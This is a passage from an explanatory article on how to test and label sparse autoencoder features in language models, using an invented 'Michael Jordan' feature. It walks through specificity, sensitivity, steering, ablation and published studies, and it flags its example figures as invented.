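The demonstration also doesn't show how specific the effect is to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped the "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both features would therefore have passed as bridge features in a test that only counted mentions of bridges. Speaking as the Golden Gate Bridge is a more specific effect, but a fair comparison would require clamping the features for Alcatraz and San Francisco equally hard and checking what the model calls itself.

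### A stricter test for Jordan

A test of the name "Michael Jordan" should use activation levels that occur in real text and include questions that the feature should not affect. The researcher could write 100 questions about each of four subjects: Jordan, his teammate Scottie Pippen, the tennis player Serena Williams, and photosynthesis. The model answers each question twice, once with the feature clamped to 0 and once with it clamped to 7, the average level in the feature's top bin. The clamp applies only to the tokens that name the subject, because a feature that normally fires on a name would be in an unnatural state if it were at 7 on every token.

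The first measurement is the change in the percentage of correct answers between the two levels. Then

entity-specific effect = change on Jordan questions − average change on the other questions

For the other questions, the researcher should ignore plus and minus signs before averaging. Otherwise, a feature that ruined the model's answers about Pippen would get a higher score for doing so. These figures are invented:

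| Direction changed | Jordan | Pippen | Williams | Photosynthesis | Entity-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Jordan feature | +40 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 40 − 3 = 37 |
| A neighbouring feature for Bulls players | +30 | +28 | +1 | +1 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Random directions (average of 20) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The Bulls feature scores 20 mainly because two of the three comparison subjects have nothing to do with basketball. Its effect on Jordan questions is only two points larger than its effect on Pippen questions. The researcher should therefore also report the difference between Jordan and the closest comparison subject, which is 34 points for the Jordan feature.

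Wrong answers also help show what the feature does. Jordan wore number 23 and Pippen 33, so if the model starts to answer 23 when asked for Pippen's number, the feature is adding something about Jordan. A nonsense answer may only mean that the clamp is disrupting the model.

With 100 questions per subject, these figures are fairly rough. If the clamp corrects 42 answers about Jordan and makes two correct ones wrong, the change is 40 percentage points, but the true value could be anywhere from about 30 to 50. Repeating the test at 0.5 and 4, the average levels in the lower two bins, would show where the effect begins. If it appears at 4 but not at 0.5, that is evidence that the feature affects answers about Jordan only at moderate and high levels.

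Random directions should be the same length as d, so that each push moves the model's vector equally far. But a model may respond more to a push along any learned feature than to one along a random direction. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used other features as controls, and set the strength of each so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed total amount. This holds the size of the effect constant, so the comparison is of what each feature does.

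### An audit of GPT-4's labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 paper by Jing Huang and colleagues, was one of the first large tests of machine-written labels. It checked the labels that OpenAI had GPT-4 write for neurons in GPT-2 XL against both the neurons' firing and their causal effect. The researchers chose 300 neurons at random from the top 0.6%, about 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

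The researchers interpreted each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the label and only on such text. They counted any activation above zero as firing. To test "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each in a sentence. To test "only", they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid.

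| Claim | Result | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires on all text that fits the label | It fired on 64% (sensitivity) | 36% |
| The neuron fires only on text that fits the label | 50% of its activations fit (specificity) | 50% |

The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained information about their neurons.

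One neuron had a label about the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists. The neuron fired on "Einstein" but not in a sentence about Stephen Hawking, and it fired in a sentence about a software engineer. OpenAI's scores did not predict such errors. Among the 300 labels, the correlation between the scores and F1 was −0.1, though a weak correlation is less surprising when every label in the sample has a high score.

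The researchers tested causal effect with an interchange intervention. They ran the model on one text, recorded a neuron's value, and set the same neuron to that value while the model processed a second text. If a neuron represents years, giving it the value from "The year after 2000 is" while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

The researchers ran such tests for labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which together covered about 80,000 neurons. For locations, the model had to name a country's capital. They swapped the values of 1% to 100% of the neurons in a layer, choosing them by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how well their activity tracked the concept in the test sentences. Swapping neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where the labels did better. Swapping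 neurons chosen by activity worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect.

The researchers never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This counts against calling any one of those neurons "the location neuron" in the causal sense, but also suggests that GPT-2 XL spreads such information across hundreds of neurons. Changing an SAE feature may have more effect, since its direction d can combine many neurons.

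The audit also raised a problem with the wording of labels. One GPT-4 label is "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". It's unclear whether this means the neuron should fire on Paris, so two careful testers could calculate different error rates for the same label. The Neuronpedia label "references to basketball players, specifically Kevin Durant" has the same ambiguity.

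### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity and leaves related attributes alone. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. For the 928 laureates, the attributes include field, birth year and country of birth.

Suppose a researcher has found a group of features that seems to represent a city's continent. While Meta's Llama 2 7B completes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher gives those features the values they have in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be French. The benchmark combines the two results:

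score = ½ × (share of target answers that change correctly + share of other answers that stay the same)

Swapping in values from another sentence keeps each feature within the range that real text produces. According to the paper, most possible interventions set a model's representations to values that no input would produce.

| What the researchers changed | Score on new entities | Score on new sentences |
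|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from an SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A set of directions trained to pass both halves of the test | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would get about 50%. It would change no target answers and leave all the others the same. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo would also get about 50% at best. The SAE result is therefore poor, but it is weak evidence about the much larger SAEs in which researchers have found features for people. This SAE had only 16,384 features, and the method passed the SAE's reconstruction errors on to the model.

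Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, as one would expect, since the two usually go together. A researcher testing a Jordan feature should expect similar side effects. If an intervention made the model treat Jordan as a baseball player, the team it names for him should also change.

A feature named after a person, such as "Michael Jordan", should affect many facts about that person, whereas a feature named after an attribute, such as "continent", should affect one fact about many entities. If ablating the "Michael Jordan" feature affects answers about Jordan's sport but not his birthplace, college or shoes, a better label might be "Jordan as a basketball player". If it affects answers about every player's sport, the label should be "basketball".

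### Effects the label did not predict

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested the same model five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, measuring the side effects of changing 29 features related to social bias and politics. The researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on tests of general and medical knowledge held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, so they looked for side effects only within it.

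Many effects matched the labels. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But the feature also increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it didn't seem to fire on text about immigration. A feature with an immigration label changed those answers by only 3.9 points.

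A "gender bias awareness" feature, which fires on discussions of gender bias, increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label named the topic correctly, but a reader might well have expected the feature to reduce bias. Anthropic noted that labels written from activating text describe a subject and don't show in which direction a feature will change the model's behavior.

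Some of these side effects may come from how the model associates topics rather than from the features themselves. In preliminary experiments, instructions in the prompt gave similarly mixed results on immigration and abortion. As a comparable control in the Jordan test, the researcher could leave the feature alone and add a sentence about Jordan before each question. If this changes the answers about Pippen as much as the clamp does, those changes are weak evidence against the name.

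Steering has side effects in models other than Claude too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering features to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests also lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals can't explain the lower scores. In the Jordan test, such general damage would appear as wrong answers about photosynthesis.

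### Labels written from effects

A label written from activating text can miss a feature's effect, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing the label from the effect instead. One calculates which tokens the direction d promotes, by taking its dot product with the vector that the model uses to score each possible next token. The list of tokens on the Kevin Durant feature's page was made this way. The other clamps the feature while the model runs on 32 random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

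They compared these labels with ones written from top examples, on features and neurons from four models. To test a label against the feature's effect, they had the model continue short openings such as "I think" with the feature clamped to increasing values, then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read all three sets and chose which one matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

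Labels based on top examples were better for predicting what activates a feature, while labels based on outputs were better for identifying its effect, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually produced the best labels on both tests.

The researchers then compared labels from the two sources by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The last column below gives invented examples of how each result might look for a feature whose top examples are all about Jordan:

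| How the two labels compare | Share | What a Jordan feature might promote |
|---|---|---|
| They match | 41% | Jordan's name and career |
| Each describes a different part, and together they make sense | 23% | Shoes and advertising |
| The output label is more general | 23% | Basketball players of all kinds |
| They have no clear connection | 13% | Words about hair |

In the third case, the label from top examples is too narrow to describe the feature's effect. Such a label can be just as misleading in the second case. One feature in the study fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so neither "business" nor "war" is a good label on its own.

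The judge's task was too easy to justify naming a feature after one entity. The two random alternatives will almost never be about basketball, so "Michael Jordan" and "basketball players" would both lead the judge to the right set of texts. The test would be much harder if the alternatives were features for Pippen and the Bulls. The token lists also represent full names poorly, because a full name usually takes more than one token.

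Output labels can still help with features that seem never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features from Gemma 2 2B that had no recorded activations and wrote prompts using the tokens those features promoted. The prompts activated 62% of the features in SAEs trained on the model's main activation vector and 9.1% of those in SAEs trained on the output of individual layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they are weak evidence about what would activate the features in ordinary writing. But if the feature for a little-known athlete never fired in the sample, the tokens it promotes could suggest whose name to try.

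*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to pictures. The researchers gave models that handle both images and text a blank white image, added one visual feature's direction to the activations, and asked what the image showed. Random directions of the same length produced much worse labels, so the descriptions depended on the feature.

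On most measures, labels from the blank image were worse than labels written from the top five images. In one test, the researchers generated pictures from each label and checked whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. On Gemma 3, labels from the blank image had an area under the ROC curve of 0.675, compared with 0.791 for labels from top images with the active regions highlighted. Labels made by showing the model the top images while adding the feature's direction scored highest, at 0.838.

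The blank image did prevent one error that matters for entity labels, which is naming a feature after the subject of its top images when it responds to the background. The top images for one feature led the model to write "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image produced a description of branches and berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. For 125 of them, the blank image gave a label about the background and the highlighted top images gave one about an animal. Adding the feature's direction while showing the top images reduced this number only slightly, to 116 or 117 depending on the model. The 300 features are not a representative sample, and the counts assume that the background label was right. Still, a feature for basketball courts could be named "Michael Jordan" in the same way if he appeared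 in all its top photographs.

### A real effect under the wrong name

Turning up a feature can make a model name Jordan more often even if the feature isn't specific to Jordan. Suppose a model completes "My favourite athlete is" with Jordan 10% of the time, other basketball players 10% and athletes from other sports 80%. A researcher turns up a feature for basketball in general, which makes every basketball player ten times as likely relative to athletes from other sports. The weights are now 100, 100 and 80, so Jordan's share rises from 10% to about 36%.

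Jordan would dominate the output because he was already the basketball player most likely to be named, and the experiment would seem to confirm the feature's name. Pippen's share would have grown by the same factor, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.36%, but nobody would notice that by reading a few samples. Measuring how much each name's probability grows, instead of checking which name appears most often, would reveal the mistake.

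Ablation can mislead in a similar way. If a feature labeled "Jordan" actually marks names as familiar, removing it could stop the model from answering questions about Jordan, but it would do the same for Madonna. The effect on Jordan is real, but the label is wrong because the ablation affects answers about other people just as much.

### When nothing changes

If ablating the Jordan feature in a given layer and on given tokens doesn't change the model's answers, the feature wasn't necessary there for those questions. The researcher shouldn't claim that the feature controls what the model writes about Jordan, but the name may still accurately describe when the feature fires.

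Ablating a feature may also have no effect because other features are enough to produce the answer without it. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a later unit that needs a total of at least 4 to produce the answer "basketball". Ablating any one of them leaves at least 4, so the answer stays the same and each feature appears to do nothing. Ablating the first two together leaves 2, and the answer changes. A researcher who finds no effect should ablate the feature along with others that fire on Jordan, and compare the result with ablating the others alone.

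The ablation may also come too late. Templeton and colleagues studied only a middle layer, and for some prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps there. They suspected that most of the relevant computation happened in earlier or later layers. The model may already have copied the information it needs from the name to later tokens before the SAE's layer, in which case ablating the feature on the name would not remove that information from the later tokens.

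A researcher who looks only at final answers can easily miss small effects. An ablation might reduce the probability of "basketball" from 99% to 80% and still leave it by far the most likely answer. Measuring probabilities would reveal the drop. Even if none of 100 answers changes, the ablation could still change the answers to up to about 3% of similar questions.

A failure to find an effect when clamping upward is also hard to interpret, because the level may be too low or the question may already settle the answer. Turning up a Jordan feature won't do much to a question whose answer is "photosynthesis", as the label predicts. A failure is more informative when a Jordan feature should make a difference, as with "Which player wore number 23 for Chicago?" *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats one task that shows the expected effect as strong evidence for a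 label, and each task that doesn't as further reason for doubt. For an entity label, the one success should also include a comparison with other people, since a basketball feature could produce the same effect.

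## Choosing the final label: a worked example

After running these tests, a researcher still has to choose the label. The feature in this example and all its numbers are invented, and the numbers are unrelated to those in earlier sections. An explainer has read the feature's top examples in a collection of sports writing and named it "Michael Jordan".

### Three cut-offs, three sets of figures

The feature is active on 10,000 tokens in the collection, and its highest activation is 20. A judge reads all 10,000 in context and decides which ones refer to Jordan:

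| Activation level, as a share of the maximum | Active tokens | About Jordan | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 400 | 384 (96%) | 0.70 |
| 20% to 50% | 1,600 | 880 (55%) | 0.30 |
| Below 20% | 8,000 | 480 (6%) | 0.08 |

The researcher also searches the collection for Jordan without using the feature, and finds 2,180 mentions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each mention is one token. These counts give the label's specificity and sensitivity at three cut-offs:

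| What counts as active | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 1,744 ÷ 10,000 = 17.4% | 1,744 ÷ 2,180 = 80.0% |
| Above 20% of the maximum | 1,264 ÷ 2,000 = 63.2% | 1,264 ÷ 2,180 = 58.0% |
| Above 50% of the maximum | 384 ÷ 400 = 96.0% | 384 ÷ 2,180 = 17.6% |

Both fractions have the same numerator, so each is a check on the other. Suppose the judge had found 12 tokens about Jordan, instead of six, in a sample of 100 from the bottom bin. The estimate for that bin would be 960 and the total would be 2,224, more than the number of Jordan mentions the search found in the whole collection. That would mean either that the sample happened to contain too many Jordan tokens or that the search missed some mentions.

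The label fits somewhat better when activations are weighted by size. The three bins contribute 400 × 0.7 = 280, 1,600 × 0.3 = 480 and 8,000 × 0.08 = 640, for a total of 1,400. The Jordan tokens contribute about 269 + 264 + 38 = 571, or 41%, so most of the feature's activation still falls on tokens about something else.

### Trying "basketball players"

The judge rereads the 8,256 active tokens that weren't about Jordan and finds that 5,000 of them name other basketball players, whom the collection mentions 50,000 times. Together with the 1,744 active tokens about Jordan, that makes 6,744 that fit the label "basketball players". The label therefore has a specificity of 6,744 ÷ 10,000 = 67.4% and a sensitivity of 6,744 ÷ 52,180 = 12.9%.

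Neither plain label is good enough. "Michael Jordan" is wrong for 83% of the tokens on which the feature is active. "Basketball players" fits most of those tokens, but anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the feature to be active on more than 45,000 other mentions. It also does not show that the feature is active on 80% of Jordan mentions but only 10% of mentions of other players.

Sorting the other players by activation level helps:

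| Activation level | Jordan | Other basketball players | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 384 (96%) | 10 (2.5%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| 20% to 50% | 880 (55%) | 640 (40%) | 80 (5%) |
| Below 20% | 480 (6%) | 4,350 (54%) | 3,170 (40%) |

A clumsy but accurate label for this table is "Michael Jordan above 50% of maximum; Jordan and some other basketball players from 20% to 50%; mixed below 20% (sports text)".

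Before settling for "some", the researcher should list the players named by the 5,000 tokens. If they were all Jordan's Chicago teammates, and the collection mentioned those teammates 8,000 times, "Bulls players" would be a much better label, with the same specificity as "basketball players" and a sensitivity of 66%. In this example the names come from many teams, so "some" has to stay.

### Where to put the cut-off

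One common way to choose a cut-off is to maximise the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity ÷ (specificity + sensitivity)

The F1 score for "Michael Jordan" is 0.29 when any activation counts, 0.60 when only activations above 20% count, and 0.30 when only those above 50% count. The 20% cut-off is clearly the best of the three, but 37% of the activations above it still aren't about Jordan. F1 also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, although they aren't equally important for most uses.

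*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses a method that needs no judge. It finds a natural break in the activation levels instead of counting everything above zero. The break divides the activations into two groups so that the levels within each group are as similar as possible. If every activation of the Jordan feature were at its bin's average level, the break would fall between the bottom bin and the other two, which again suggests about 20%. But the calculation uses only the sizes of the activations, so it would give the same answer even if none of the texts were about Jordan.

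Another approach is to try several cut-offs and require the best one to beat a trivial rule. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) tries five, from 0.1 to 0.9 of the scaled range, and accepts a feature if its F1 at any of them exceeds the F1 of always answering "yes" by a fixed margin. If a share π of the examples contains the concept, always answering "yes" has a specificity of π and a sensitivity of 1, so its F1 is 2π ÷ (1 + π). On a contrast set where half the texts are about Jordan, that is 0.67, so a feature that scored 0.6 would do worse than the trivial rule. In ordinary text, Jordan is so rare that the rule scores almost zero and is easy to beat. Taking the best of five cut-offs can also raise a feature's score by chance, so the researcher should choose the cut-off on one half of the text and report the figures from the other half.

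Percentages of the maximum are also unstable, because the maximum comes from a single token in a single sample. If someone later finds a text that activates the Jordan feature at 30 instead of 20, "above 50%" will mean above 15 instead of above 10, and the published figures will no longer apply. A label should therefore give the activation level itself, which here means using cut-offs of 4 and 10.

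Even the meaning of "any activation" depends on the type of SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that a standard SAE treats a feature as active if its value is above zero, a JumpReLU SAE if its value is above a learned threshold, and a TopK SAE only if it is among a fixed number of the strongest features, typically 32, 64 or 128.

### One name, for browsing

Someone who browses thousands of features needs short labels. "Michael Jordan" is acceptable as a heading in a list if the reader can open it and find the rest of the description.

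Several features can share a name, though, so a feature's number should always appear next to its name. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. One of them, "plural nouns", was on 101 features. A reader who knew only a feature's label would on average have about seven candidates to choose from. Many of these labels describe grammar, and people's names are probably shared less often. But a large SAE can easily split Jordan among several features, each of which might get his name.

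The experts evidently knew that their labels were too simple. McCann points out that 39 of the 70 features with an added note had hedges in their notes, such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". Readers don't see these hedges when a website shows only the label.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured language for labels, with separate symbols for an exact string, the forms of a word, a category of meaning and the context. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the fourth. On nine of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with the structured labels as with ordinary ones.

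Some structured labels were too terse, however. One was only "musician", although the feature fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift and the word "guitarist" would not activate it strongly. "Basketball players" could similarly mislead readers into thinking that "point guard" activates the Jordan feature. The structured language can express "the word 'Jordan' in a basketball context", but it has no symbol for activation level, so it can't express how activation differs between Jordan and the other players.

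A simple solution is to write the label at several lengths. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an explainer to write a short label, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. A list could show "Michael Jordan" and add "strongest on Jordan, weaker on some other basketball players" when the reader points at the label.

### A name with a cut-off, for monitoring

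A monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so its label needs a numerical threshold. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) gives each concept its own threshold. A concept above its threshold counts as present and can be used in logical rules.

For the Jordan feature, "Michael Jordan above 10" gives only 16 false alarms in the whole collection but misses 82% of mentions. It can still be useful for monitoring, because a monitor usually has to detect a passage rather than every mention in it. If a passage mentions Jordan ten times and each mention has an independent 17.6% chance of activating the feature above 10, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. The real figure would probably be lower, because mentions in the same passage resemble one another and the feature may miss them all for the same reason.

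*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) supports relying on the strongest tokens, though it mostly covers directions from trained classifiers rather than SAE features. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above 98% of the tokens without it, so no single threshold separated the two groups. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one token that stood out. Detecting concepts from the strongest tokens gave an F1 of 0.83 on a standard image collection, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens. Performance fell when detection used more than the top 5% to 10% of activations on the concept.

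Averaging would work badly for the Jordan feature too. In a passage of 128 tokens, one strong mention, with an activation of 14, gives an average of 0.11, while ten weak activations of 1.6, the average level in the bottom bin, give 0.125. The passage with the weak activations would rank higher, although only 6% of activations at that level are about Jordan. *ActivationReasoning* averages by default when it combines tokens, which may suit a broad topic but is a poor choice for a person's name.

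The 96% may not hold outside sports writing. If the monitored text mentioned Jordan a tenth as often and the off-label activations stayed as common, about 38 of every 54 alarms would be correct, or 71%. Whoever runs the monitor should recalculate specificity on the text being monitored.

### A graded description, for steering

Steering can set the feature to any level, including levels at which the name doesn't fit. Someone who clamps the Jordan feature to 6 should know that texts that activate it at around that level are often about other players. The graded description includes this information, but it covers only the texts that activate the feature. A description of the feature's effect on output needs its own range of levels.

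Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from its top texts. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 500, about a third of the usual length of the activation vector, made the model write like a contemplative philosopher instead. At a strength of 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared completely.

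The philosopher's voice was fully coherent in only a minority of samples, so part of this effect was damage to the model. The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is cleaner, because moderate steering of a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with coherent text written as "we". The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent switches, so nobody knows how common they are. A steering label should still give the strengths tested.

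Existing tools make graded descriptions hard to produce. Meng and colleagues, for example, instructed the model filtering their training labels to accept a comma-separated list only if its terms described one property. A description like "Jordan, sometimes other players, otherwise mixed" would probably fail. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead groups a feature's activating texts by meaning and writes five descriptions per feature. But it draws those texts from the top 1% by average activation, so the weaker cases may never appear. Its descriptions also vary in quality. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.85, compared with 0.65 across all five.

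### A group of features, for tracing a computation

Someone tracing how a model reaches an answer wants to know everything that represents Jordan at that point. A single feature is rarely enough, so the label then applies to a group of features.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for building a group of features. It starts with the feature that best matches the human annotations of a concept, removes the examples that feature covers, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. It keeps adding features until the group's F1 stops rising. In the paper's tests on image models, groups consistently matched concepts better than single features did.

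Suppose the researcher begins with the Jordan feature above level 4, where it covers 1,264 of the 2,180 mentions. Another feature is active on 500 tokens, of which 450 are about Jordan, and 400 of those 450 are new. None of its 50 errors overlaps with the first feature's activations. The figures change as follows:

| | Active tokens | About Jordan | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
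| Jordan feature alone | 2,000 | 1,264 | 63.2% | 58.0% | 0.60 |
| With the other feature | 2,450 | 1,664 | 67.9% | 76.3% | 0.72 |

The procedure would keep the new feature. Klotz and colleagues themselves count any activation above zero, which would make the Jordan feature look much worse and might exclude it from the group.

A good match doesn't show that the features work together in the model. Klotz and colleagues also changed one attribute of an image at a time, and found that larger SAEs tended to match the annotations better but respond less reliably to these changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three features didn't affect the model's recipes, but suppressing all three together replaced the recipes' content with placeholder words.

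The group's label should list its member features by number, because a claim that "the Michael Jordan feature" activates "basketball" can't be checked if six features have that name. Many tracing studies already include a manual labeling step. Boggust and colleagues note that even recent work on circuits has needed skilled people to relabel features.

### What happens when experts judge the labels

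In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) watched three interpretability researchers judge machine-written labels for 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. The DECODE program displays a feature's activating texts alongside labels from three explainers. The researchers judge the labels for some features by hand, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest. Each feature came with 20 activating texts, five from each quarter of the activation range.

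A label passed only if it fitted all the activating texts and distinguished them from other text. Otherwise the expert marked the feature "Need Revision". Both plain labels for the Jordan feature would fail because neither would fit all 20 texts. If the texts were a fair sample of the feature's activations, three or four would be about Jordan, and 13 or 14 would name a basketball player of any kind.

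The experts then had to decide what had gone wrong. The label might have missed a pattern in the spelling or context, or the feature might be noisy, with no coherent pattern. No category covered a feature that is specific at high activation levels and mixed at low ones. An expert could easily have called the Jordan feature noisy, since a third of its activations are on neither Jordan nor another player. Each of the three experts classed between 43% and 46% of all features as noisy, and some of those may only have needed a graded label. Kim and colleagues accept that features with several meanings may deserve a separate category.

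Some faults appeared only when an expert compared two features. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Each label was accurate by itself, but the split was arbitrary, because nothing about "state" explains why it should have its own feature. Each expert found few features with this fault, between 18 and 57. Anyone who labels a feature "basketball players" should also compare it with neighbouring features, in case one of them fires on Jordan instead.

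Suggested labels also influenced the judgments. One expert couldn't find a pattern in the texts for feature 582 and tried a suggested label, "careful examination of records". Several texts didn't match it, so the expert marked the feature for revision. Another expert usually read the suggestions first. For feature 10361, this expert searched the texts for the suggested idea, "missing", found few matches and marked the feature for revision. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the texts did express the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two more decisions in this way.

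Kim and colleagues attribute these three reversals to anchoring, in which the suggestion determined what the expert looked for. The other two experts read the texts before the suggestions and did not show the effect. With only three people, the difference could come from personal habits. Still, following the advice to read the evidence first takes no extra work. A famous name may well bias a judge in the opposite direction. A judge who has already seen "Michael Jordan" may assume that every unnamed "he" in a match report is Jordan.

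The study's totals are less reliable than its individual cases. Each expert assigned final categories to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier categorized the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the experts' and the classifier's judgments against 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from Claude. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier between 0.23 and 0.29. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be before calling a feature noisy. The classifier's scores are too low to rely on it when deciding whether a particular feature should be named after a person.

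### What to publish with the name

A published entity label should let a reader repeat the count and see which claims nobody has tested. For the invented feature, the entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Michael Jordan above 10; Jordan and some other basketball players from 4 to 10; mixed below 4 |
| Feature | Its number, with the model, the layer, and the type and size of the SAE |
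| Text | English sports writing; the judge read all 10,000 active tokens |
| Highest activation | 20 |
| Specificity for Jordan | 17.4% at any level, 63.2% above 4, 96.0% above 10 |
| Sensitivity for Jordan | 80.0%, 58.0% and 17.6% of 2,180 mentions, at the same cut-offs |
| Other activations | 50% name other basketball players, 33% name no player |
| Related features | Numbers of the closest neighbours, and whether any fires on the missed mentions |
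| Other languages and images | Not tested |
| Effect on output | Not tested |
| Judging | The judge described the texts before seeing the suggested name |

The "not tested" entries matter because a reader may take a blank as a pass. If someone later measures the effect on output, the entry should give the entity-specific effect, the levels tested and the comparison subjects. If the judge reads only a sample, the entry should explain how the researcher drew it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes one method that uses up to 16 random activations, which for the Jordan feature would include only about three on Jordan.

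Where there is room for only one line, the label can be "Michael Jordan above 10 (96% of 400 tokens in sports text); some other players below", which is short enough for most displays.
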